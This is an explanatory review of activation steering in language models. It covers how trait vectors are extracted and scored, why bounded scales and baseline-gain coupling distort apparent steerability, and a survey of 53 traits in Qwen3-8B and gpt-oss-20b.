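# How well activation steering changes behavioural traits, and why some traits resist it

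## How steering works and how its effect on a trait is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. A researcher computes a vector that represents a trait, such as sycophancy or extraversion, and adds it to the model's activations, the numbers passed from one stage of its computation to the next. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares steering with two older methods, fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the parameters set during training), and prompting, which changes the input. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model at once.

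Steering raises some traits from almost nothing to the top of the scale but hardly changes others. A trait may hardly change because the model already shows it or because the vector fails to bring it out. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how researchers build the vector and what they count as an effect.

### What the vector acts on

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position as a long list of numbers, the activation. Each layer in a stack computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in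 small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model uses the final total to compute a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next, then turns these scores into probabilities.

Layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, and a researcher can add a vector to it too. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever is added stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector added at a middle layer reaches all the layers after it. They also saw hints that some components delete earlier contributions, which means a model may be able to undo part of the steering vector's effect.

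Steering starts from the model's default manner, which comes largely from post-training. Pretraining on a huge body of text lets a model continue in the voice of many different characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction tuning and preference learning as then teaching the model to play one of them, the helpful and harmless Assistant. The default activations lay close to the vectors for "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma 2 27B, and far from those for "petty" and "sarcastic" in Llama 3.3 70B. Such models would probably score high on calm and low on sarcasm before steering.

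### From prompts to a steering vector

Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researcher writes system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that call for it, and others that call for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. For every answer the researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer, averages it over the answer's tokens, then averages within each group and subtracts. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, build their vectors in this way. In symbols:

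$$v_{t,\ell} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mu_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(a_i), \qquad \mu_- = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h_\ell(b_j)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the answers that show trait $t$, $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are those that do not, and $h_\ell$ of an answer is its average activation at layer $\ell$, taken over its tokens. The two group averages are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The result is the steering vector. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds a multiple of it at the same layer:

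$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{t,\ell}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive value should strengthen the trait, a negative one should weaken it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and the activations averaged (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector (2, 0), because the averages differ in the first dimension and their shared value in the second cancels. If the activation partway through a new answer is (0.5, 2), steering with a coefficient of 1.5 adds (3, 0), and the activation becomes (3.5, 2).

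The size of the change to the model's activations depends on both the coefficient and the length of the vector it multiplies, which varies with the trait and the model. A coefficient of 2 in one paper may therefore produce a smaller change than a coefficient of 1 in another. Lu and colleagues address this by scaling their vectors to the average length of the residual stream at the relevant layer.

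The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on the layer where it is added, so a vector can seem weak simply because the layer was poorly chosen. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five different layers with a coefficient of 1. With the carelessness vector, the trait scored 84.4 out of 100 at layer 20 and less than 18 at each of the other four. Many researchers steer near the middle of the network. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, uses one layer at about half the model's depth for every trait. In the 28-layer Qwen model, that rule would have selected a layer near layer 15, where carelessness scored 15.6.

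### Where the method came from

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love.

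A vector computed from a single pair is noisy, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024). Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that matches the trait and the other ends with the other letter. They recorded the activation at that letter, averaged the differences between the paired activations, and added the resulting vector at every token after the prompt. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the extraction formula above applies here too. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy and refusal.

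Both recipes require somebody to write or find contrasting examples for each new behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated that step in *Persona Vectors* (2025). In their pipeline, a strong language model takes a written description of the trait and produces five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and a rubric for scoring it. The pipeline uses half of the questions to extract the vector and the other half to test it. This made it practical to survey dozens of traits, because a researcher only has to describe a trait to try extracting a vector for it.

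The method depends on the model first producing the trait on request. Researchers usually discard answers that fail to show the trait. *Persona Matters* keeps only those that a second model rates at 50 or more out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" into the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the positive examples, leaving none to average. They classify traits as natural (present by default), steerable, or intractable, meaning that the standard method yields no usable effect.

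### Three kinds of score

The narrowest measure uses two-option questions. Panickssery and colleagues give an example for corrigibility, a model's readiness to accept changes to itself: developers would like the model to use more slang, and it can consent (A) or decline (B). The logit difference is the raw score of the trait-matching answer minus that of its opposite,

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

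With logits of 5 for A and 3 for B, the logit difference is 2. Panickssery and colleagues reported the probability of the matching answer, which is about 0.88 for a difference of 2 when A and B are the only options. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) chose the logit difference because it is likely to follow changes in the activations more linearly and, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. They computed it at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of that line steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. The measure is exact and takes little compute, but it covers the model's choice of a letter, not its behaviour in open conversation.

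Questionnaires come from personality psychology, where the most common scheme is the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and a willingness to consider new ideas. Conscientiousness is self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Extraversion is sociability, energy and boldness. Agreeableness is kindness, empathy and a willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, moodiness and emotional instability. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, such as "is talkative", and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The score for a trait is the average rating across its statements, after reversing the ratings of negatively worded ones.

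A researcher can give these statements to a steered model and record its numerical answers. Feng and colleagues considered such self-reports unsuitable for language models because they often differ from the models' behaviour. Instead, they had GPT-4o rewrite each item as a scenario, let the steered model respond, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the response from 1 to 5. A "questionnaire score" may therefore be based on either a model's description of itself or its behaviour in a scenario.

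Judge scores are based on open questions instead of a questionnaire. The steered model answers the questions, and another language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, usually from 0 to 100. Panickssery and colleagues observed that heavy steering degrades the text, so a barely readable answer can still get a high trait score. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) therefore uses a separate judge prompt to assess coherence.

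To check GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, Feng and colleagues asked three human experts to rate 200 answers. The experts' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 on average. The answers for each trait came from four coefficients between −1 and 2, so a judge could do well just by separating faint expression from strong expression. The correlation is weaker evidence that the judge can detect small differences near the top of a scale. The choice of questions may matter more than the choice of judge. On open questions written for the traits, GPT-4.1-mini's scores, averaged over the same four coefficients, were about 46 out of 100 for carelessness and about 11 for self-interest. On scenarios adapted from the Big Five Inventory, self-interest scored slightly higher than carelessness, at 2.35 out of 5 compared with 2.15.

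### Baseline, gain and headroom

Baseline expression is the unsteered model's score. The steering gain is the steered score minus the baseline, and headroom is the top of the scale minus the baseline. A few of Feng and colleagues' judge scores show how differently these quantities can combine. Their vectors represent opposite ends of each Big Five trait, such as "dependable" and "careless" for conscientiousness.

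| Trait | Baseline | Score at coefficient 2 | Gain | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 97.2 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 97.7 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 97.1 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 92.7 | −0.8 | 6.5 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 20.8 | 13.1 | 92.3 |

Compassion gained only 6 points, but that was two thirds of the headroom left on the scale. Self-interest gained twice as much but left most of its headroom unused. Feng and colleagues attribute the flat score for dependability to a ceiling effect, meaning that the baseline was already too near the top of the scale for a large gain. The headroom column directly supports this explanation. They attribute the low score for self-interest to safety training, but this is conjecture, because a poor steering vector would produce the same numbers.

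Gains also depend on how they are calculated. Zeng and colleagues average the gain over all the layers they test, whereas the table above gives scores at a single well-chosen layer. A trait can respond strongly at one layer and still have a modest average gain. In the five-layer comparison by Feng and colleagues, for example, the gain for carelessness at a coefficient of 1 is about 82 points at the best layer and about 23 on average.

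### Steering as a test of linear representation

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes how strongly a concept is present in an activation as the activation's projection, or how far it extends along that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the push raised the projection from 0.5 to 3.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are.

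Researchers can also look for such directions by training a simple classifier on the activations, but the classifier may succeed by using information that plays no part in producing the output. Steering changes the activations themselves. If a direction carries the trait, moving the activations along it should change behaviour, and moving them further should change it more, so many researchers treat steering as a test of the hypothesis.

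Feng and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the coefficient and the questionnaire score for most of their vectors, and read this as strong linearity. But a curved relationship can also produce a correlation that high. In their judge scores, nervousness rises by 6, 33 and 51 points over three equal steps of the coefficient, and the correlation is still 0.95. Steering also doesn't need strict linearity to work in practice; Ostermann and colleagues argue that approximate linear structure at some points in the network is enough.

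Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues suggest that when steering did not change a behaviour, the examples may have been too few or too poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or one name may cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Even a good vector can show no effect on a bounded scale if the score is already close to the limit it is being steered towards.

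## What a limited scale predicts before any experiment

Percentages and judge scores have upper and lower limits, so a vector that works equally well on every trait will still produce unequal gains. For two-option questions, the formula that converts logits to probabilities gives the exact size of this distortion.

### One push, several gains

When a model chooses between two answers, the probability $p$ of the trait-matching one is the logistic function of the logit difference $m$:

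$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

The second expression is the slope of the curve, which is the gain in probability per unit of logit difference for a small change. The slope peaks at 0.25 when the baseline probability is 50%. It is about 0.05 at a baseline of 95% and 0.0025 at a baseline of 0.25%.

Suppose steering adds 2 to every trait's logit difference, or subtracts 2 when the researcher reverses the sign of the coefficient.

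| Baseline logit difference | Baseline probability | After +2 | Gain (points) | After −2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 4 | 73% | 22 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 | 12% | 38 |
| −3 | 5% | 27% | 22 | 0.7% | 4 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 0.03% | 0.2 |

The push multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, about 7.4, in every row, but a trait at 50% gains 38 points, while one at 95% gains 4 and one at 0.25% gains less than 2. Traits that the model strongly shows or strongly suppresses therefore look resistant. The suppressed ones are easier to misjudge because they have almost the whole scale above them, so their small gains don't look like an effect of the scale. A trait near the top is also much easier to lower than to raise. At 95%, the same push can lower it by 22 points but raise it by only 4.

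Converting judge scores from 0 to 100 into logits, as if they were probabilities, roughly corrects for the limited scale. In the scores from Feng and colleagues given earlier, compassion rose from 90.8 to 97.1 and self-interest from 7.7 to 20.8. These are similar increases on the logit scale, about 1.2 and 1.1, while carelessness, which went from 2.8 to 96.2, rose by 6.8. Carelessness also started lower than self-interest, so a low baseline alone can't explain why self-interest gained so little. The correction becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where going from 97 to 98 adds 0.4 logits and a judge may seldom give full marks.

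Averaging over questions can hide the effect of a limited scale. Suppose a model almost always gives the matching answer to half of the questions ($m = 6$) and almost never to the other half ($m = -6$). A push of +2 raises its average by only 0.9 points, even though that average starts at 50%, far from either end of the scale. A researcher therefore needs to know how the baseline varies between questions as well as its mean.

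### Why the response should be S-shaped

The table assumes that steering adds the same amount to the logit difference whatever the baseline. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a reason to expect this. They describe a model's behaviour as the result of a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. If the model represents the concept as a direction, the log-odds of the concept rise in a straight line with the activation's projection onto that direction. Adding a multiple of the steering vector then adds a constant to the log-odds. Examples of the trait in the prompt add to them too:

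$$m = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the baseline without steering or examples, $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $\gamma$ and $\delta$ determine how quickly the effect of the examples accumulates. $a$ is the effect of one unit of the coefficient and corresponds to what Tan and colleagues call steerability.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes/no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the four constants, then predicted the model's average probabilities at coefficients left out of the fit. These predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the observed values. With many examples in the prompt, behaviour stayed near the ceiling at every coefficient they plotted. This is good evidence for the ceiling effect, because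 the model and the trait stayed the same and only the baseline changed.

The formula held only in the range −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas that started low and that the model learned quickly from examples, which favoured clean curves. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar curve from a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words and training has reproduced the word frequencies perfectly. As the coefficient grows, the probability of the target concept follows a tanh curve, which is a stretched and shifted logistic curve, although the coefficient may need rescaling first. The probability of most individual words in the concept instead rises, peaks and then falls as a few words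 come to dominate.

To check this on free text, they steered eleven models and had a judge mark whether each answer showed the concept. The curves were "mostly sigmoidal". Some departed from the S-shape because punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text became incoherent. The success rate rises and then falls as the coefficient grows if a study counts only coherent answers as successes, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does.

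Taimeskhanov and colleagues also point out that sampled answers can miss a change in the underlying probabilities. They sampled 32 answers per prompt. If steering raises the probability of a trait sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%, more than half of samples that size will still contain no instance of it.

### Why baseline and gain correlate anyway

With scores for dozens of traits, a researcher might look for a ceiling effect by correlating baseline with gain. Even random numbers produce a negative correlation between the two, so finding one doesn't show that the traits a model already expresses are harder to strengthen.

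Let $x$ be the baseline, $y$ the steered score and $g = y - x$ the gain. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ have nothing to do with each other and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The baseline enters the gain with a minus sign, so their covariance is $-\sigma^2$, while the variance of the gain is $2\sigma^2$. The correlation is therefore

$$r_{x,g} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\sigma} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

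Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, because one of the two variables forms part of the other. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that pressure fell more in patients who started with higher pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

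Brain stimulation studies are a closer parallel to steering, because they also compare behaviour with and without an intervention. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, generated 50 pairs of random numbers to stand for performance before and after stimulation. The two sets were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04, but baseline and change correlated at −0.67. When they split the imaginary subjects into high and low performers, the low group still seemed to improve and the high group to get worse, and both changes were statistically significant.

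Noise in the scores adds a second bias, regression to the mean. A trait whose baseline was high by chance will tend to score lower the next time, with or without steering. If noise accounts for 40% of the variance in the baselines, a regression of gain on baseline will give a slope of about −0.4 even when the true slope is zero. Short question sets and inconsistent judges increase the noise, and with it the bias.

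In practice baseline and steered scores usually have some relation to each other. For a correlation $r$ between them, and a ratio $s$ of the steered scores' standard deviation to that of the baselines, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a formula equivalent to

$$r_{x,g} = \frac{s\,r - 1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 - 2\,s\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and equal spread, the correlation between baseline score and change is −0.5. If a ceiling halves the spread of the steered scores, the correlation becomes −0.87. A ceiling effect therefore produces a strong negative correlation, but finding such a correlation doesn't establish that there is a ceiling effect.

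The formula comes from a dispute over whether stroke patients regain a fixed share of the function they lost. *Recovery after stroke* argues that a correlation between baseline and change is spurious when it is stronger than the correlation between baseline and outcome. By that rule, the −0.87 above would count as spurious, since baseline and outcome correlate at only 0.5. The paper also warns that a scale with a ceiling makes such spurious correlations likely even when measurement has no noise.

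*Proportional Recovery After Stroke* replies that the relationship is real but has two equivalent descriptions. The slope of gain on headroom and the slope of outcome on baseline always add up to 1. For steering, a headroom slope of 1 would mean that the steered score doesn't depend on the baseline. This happens either when steering takes every trait to the top of the scale or when the steered scores are random, and a plot of those scores would show which. The same caution applies to correlations between baseline and gain for the human values that *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steered and scored on a six-point questionnaire.

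Steering researchers can avoid the coupling more easily than doctors can, because they can run the same model at many coefficients. Tan and colleagues fit their line to coefficients spaced evenly on both sides of zero. The unsteered score doesn't affect the slope of a least-squares fit to such points, so a researcher can correlate steerability with baseline without building in a negative correlation. With judge scores, the researcher can measure the baseline on one half of the questions and the gain on the other, so that the same chance errors don't affect both numbers. With either method, the scale's ceiling still limits how far a score can rise.

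### Telling the explanations of a small gain apart

A small gain in a trait score may mean that the score was already near the top of the scale, that later layers weaken or cancel the steering effect, or that the vector doesn't represent the trait.

If the unsteered model already scores near the top of the scale, steering towards the trait should raise the logit difference by a normal amount but barely change the probability, and a negative coefficient should lower the score sharply. Heavy steering also damages the text, which could by itself lower a high score for a trait such as dependability. Steering with a random vector of the same length as a control shows how much of the fall comes from this damage. Open-ended questions have no logit difference to check, but the researcher can make the scale harder by using questions on which the unsteered model shows the trait less often, or a rubric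 that keeps the top marks for extreme cases. Fan and colleagues instead drop every combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already shows the concept. Their remaining failures can't come from a lack of room on the scale, but the method doesn't show how the dropped cases would have responded to steering.

A push can also shrink on its way through the network, because a transformer normalises the activation before each layer's computations, rescaling it to a roughly standard size. For example, pushing an activation of (0, 10) by 10 along the first dimension gives (10, 10), and after rescaling to length 1 the first component is 0.71. Doubling the push to 20 raises this component to 0.89, and doubling it again to 40 raises it only to 0.97.

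Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a transformer with normalisation, the output logits approach a fixed limit as the steering coefficient grows. This limit depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt. So steering along one direction can't raise the logit difference forever, even though the difference has no upper limit in principle. A logit difference that levels off at large coefficients would point to this kind of saturation.

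Moving the vector past the normalisation step is a more direct test. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) did this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 largely restored performance. This shows that normalisation can weaken a steering vector, but because the experiment concerned mathematics, it doesn't show how often this happens for behavioural traits.

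Later layers might instead cancel the steering vector specifically. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components delete what earlier ones contributed, which would make this possible. Cancellation can be tested by comparing how much of the steering vector and of several random vectors of equal length remains a few layers after each is added. Normalisation shrinks random vectors too, so faster fading of the steering vector would suggest cancellation, but wouldn't prove it, because later layers may have converted the trait information into a different direction and still be using it.

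If the vector misses the trait, a vector from other examples, another extraction method or another layer may succeed, which would show that the problem was the first vector. Repeated failure is harder to interpret. For phi-4-mini-instruct, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly, that their extraction method may be inadequate, or that the model may not represent the concept distinctly at all. If a system prompt makes the model show the trait, the model can produce the behaviour, so the third explanation becomes unlikely.

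### Whether a working vector is the only one

Several different vectors may also succeed equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector as the correct one. For a small push, the change in the output logits is approximately $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each dimension of the activation. If the logits do not respond at all to some direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

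$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to a steering vector therefore gives another vector with the same effect. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and the steering vector is (2, 0). If the output did not depend on the second dimension, (2, 5) and (2, −40) would have the same effect as (2, 0), although they point in very different directions.

The proof covers steering at a single layer, with pushes small enough for the approximation to hold, and it assumes at least one inert direction. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that is inert on one prompt may not be inert on another. Two vectors have the same effect on every prompt only if their difference is inert on every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that such a direction exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are inert,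 but they counted dimensions along which the activations hardly vary, and they acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that changes along these dimensions leave the output unaffected.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. They steered Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. The logits changed far more. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits a distance of 113 from their unsteered values, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by 118.

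Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. In Qwen, the addition changed the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length lie 1.41 lengths apart, so geometry predicts a ratio of about 0.71 if the output is equally sensitive to every direction. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which suggests that random directions affect its output less than the steering vector does. Vectors with quite different effects on the output can therefore receive similar trait scores.

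The result undermines the inference that a vector which changes a trait is how the model represents that trait. As Venkatesh and Kurapath say, it does not imply that steering is ineffective. A trait may also still be steerable when one vector fails. Adding a component that doesn't affect the output won't make that vector work, but a vector that differs in dimensions that do affect the output might.

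Successful vectors may also have more in common than their overall directions suggest. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared methods for steering refusal and found that, at the same layer, the methods worked through interchangeable parts of the network. Setting up to 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect, and some of the important entries were the same across methods. For refusal at least, comparing the important entries may reveal more about the model than comparing whole vectors.

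## A survey of 53 traits in two models

Feng and colleagues steered ten traits, the two ends of each Big Five dimension. Zeng and colleagues steered 53, which let them compare families of traits. They used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and labelled every trait natural, steerable or intractable. They conclude that training makes favoured behaviours the default, that steering barely changes these defaults, and that it mainly amplifies departures from them.

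### Traits, questions and scores

Seventeen of the traits describe how a clinician might treat a patient. They include empathy and over-pathologizing, which means mistaking ordinary distress for a disorder. Nineteen generic traits cover the Big Five, known failings of language models such as sycophancy and hallucination, and styles such as sarcasm. Eight traits describe an elementary school teacher, and nine describe an AI agent working on a task.

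Each trait has a written description of its high and low ends and 40 questions meant to draw it out. The clinician questions come from an imaginary patient, and the teaching questions come from an imaginary child. For the agentic questions, the model reads about a work situation and says what it would do next, so they test what the model says about a task, not how it carries one out.

Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector for each trait and added it at five or more layers, with coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. They kept full records for 22 of the traits, with about 200 answers for each combination of layer and coefficient. One of the two tested models, gpt-oss-20b, also scored the answers from 0 to 100.

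In those records, scores under the same settings had a standard deviation of about 15 points. It grew from 12 without steering to 17 at the highest coefficient. For some traits, including hallucination, assertiveness and empathy, steering changed the answers to some questions far more than the answers to others.

### How the labels work

The labels depend on the baseline and on the gain $\Delta_t$ of trait $t$ at the highest coefficient, averaged over the set of tested layers $L_t$:

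$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|L_t|}\sum_{\ell \in L_t}\left(s_{t,\ell,2.5} - s_{t,\ell,0}\right)$$

Here $s_{t,\ell,\alpha}$ is the mean score for the trait with steering at layer $\ell$ and coefficient $\alpha$. Two cut-offs then determine the label.

| Label | Baseline | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more, with scores trending upwards at one layer at least |
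| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

A trait with a baseline of 70 or more and a gain above 10 fits none of these labels. The only such trait was "optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, which had a baseline of 76.0 and gained 10.3 points. Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable. It cleared the 10-point cutoff by 0.3 points, which is well within the sampling error with 200 answers per setting, so this case matters little by itself. The missing label matters more, because a default that steering can still strengthen would contradict the claim that defaults barely move.

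### Results by domain

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

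The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because they leave out "evil", for which the model refused to write examples.

All nine agentic traits were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues infer that traits such as resourcefulness and adaptability belong to the models' ordinary way of handling tasks. But the questions make high baselines likely. In one, a teammate agent has stopped because its instructions were ambiguous, a deadline is close, and the model must say how it would proceed. Almost any useful answer would be resourceful. The nine traits also overlap, since a sensible plan tends to show adaptability, goal orientation and context awareness together, so the results amount to fewer than nine independent findings.

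The choice of traits also affects the comparison between domains. Zeng and colleagues intended every domain to mix desirable and undesirable behaviour, but all eight teaching traits are virtues. Most of the agentic traits are too, although the descriptions of "opportunistic" and "autonomous" mention risks. Neither list includes traits such as impatience in a teacher or carelessness in an agent. These domains may therefore look hard to steer because they contain few bad traits, and not because teaching or agentic behaviour is itself harder to steer.

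Within the teaching domain, "creative/playful" was steerable in both models and "passionate" only in Qwen3-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, "creative/playful" gained 39.8 points, while the other seven traits lost an average of 1.5 points.

The two models differed most on generic traits. Qwen3-8B had 16 steerable generic traits, while gpt-oss-20b had more at both extremes. Sycophancy, hallucination, hyperbole, sarcasm and impoliteness were steerable in both, but several personality traits that moved easily in Qwen3-8B hardly moved in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues suggest that post-training gave gpt-oss-20b firmer tendencies toward some dispositions and against others. They call this comparison exploratory because the models also differ in family and size. The same steering coefficient also may not push both models equally hard.

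### The traits that moved most and least

| | Qwen3-8B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gains | Hyperbolic | 42.3 | Hyperbolic | 45.5 |
| | Impolite | 40.8 | Creative/playful | 39.8 |
| | Protocol-rigid | 39.3 | Excessive validation | 35.0 |
| | Hallucinating | 38.6 | Sycophantic | 32.7 |
| | Enmeshment | 36.6 | Interpretive | 29.7 |
| Smallest gains | Trustworthiness | 0.1 | Respectful | −4.3 |
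| | Peacekeeping | −0.3 | Peacekeeping | −5.3 |
| | Emotional containment | −0.4 | Empathy | −8.4 |
| | Dependable | −0.5 | Emotional containment | −15.4 |
| | Respectful | −1.6 | Humorous | −27.4 |

Several of these names come from clinical practice. A protocol-rigid clinician works through a checklist whatever the patient says, and an enmeshed one takes on the patient's feelings as their own. An interpretive clinician draws confident explanations from little evidence. Emotional containment means staying calm and steady with someone in intense distress.

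Most of the large gains were in exaggerated or undesirable styles, while the traits that hardly moved in Qwen3-8B are the virtues of a good assistant. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards similar virtues often weakened them. The rule sets no lower limit on the gain of a natural trait, so "humorous" counts as one even though steering towards humour lowered its score by 27 points. One of the questions for this trait was "Tell me a joke", and any model that complies is likely to score high, so the baseline may reflect the questions more than a humorous default.

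Steering also works on desirable traits. The generic list contains seven traits that most people would welcome: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, optimism, humour and charisma. Only three generic traits were natural in Qwen3-8B and none was intractable, so at least four of these seven must have been steerable. Whether the model already shows a trait by default seems to matter more than whether people approve of it.

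### A psychologist's ratings

To compare the defaults with professional norms, Zeng and colleagues asked a board-certified psychologist to mark each clinician trait as desirable or undesirable. The psychologist, who didn't know the steering results, marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, all of which the psychologist marked as desirable: empathy, rupture recognition (noticing that the patient's trust is under strain), emotional containment, repair and accountability, epistemic humility, and trustworthiness.

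The seventh was exploratory stance, a preference for open questions over quick conclusions. The psychologist called it desirable only in moderation, and it wasn't natural in either model. Desirability matched naturalness for the other 16 of the 17 traits. If the two were unrelated, all six natural traits would fall among the seven desirable ones about once in 1,800 tries.

This match is less informative than the odds suggest, because the answer can largely be guessed from the trait names. "Premature reassurance" and "excessive validation" are faults by definition. When Zeng and colleagues explain their choice of traits, they list exactly the six natural ones as desirable norms. The psychologist confirmed that list but rated only the traits, not the models' answers, so the ratings are no evidence that a clinician would find the answers empathetic or trustworthy. Only one expert rated the traits,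 so nobody knows how far another would have agreed.

Zeng and colleagues also write that all ten undesirable traits were steerable, and they call exploratory stance steerable too. That would make eleven steerable clinician traits, but their results by domain show ten steerable and one intractable in each model, so at least one of the eleven must be an exception in each model. The match still holds, because it only requires that none of the undesirable traits is natural.

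### Predicting the label from the baseline

Testing one trait across all layers and coefficients took between 3 and 13 hours on one GPU. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a faster screen, which scores only unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions. It labels a trait natural if its baseline score is 70 or more, intractable if the model refuses to produce positive examples, and steerable otherwise. The screen agreed with the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B (92.5%) and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b (88.5%). Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 53% and 56% of traits, respectively.

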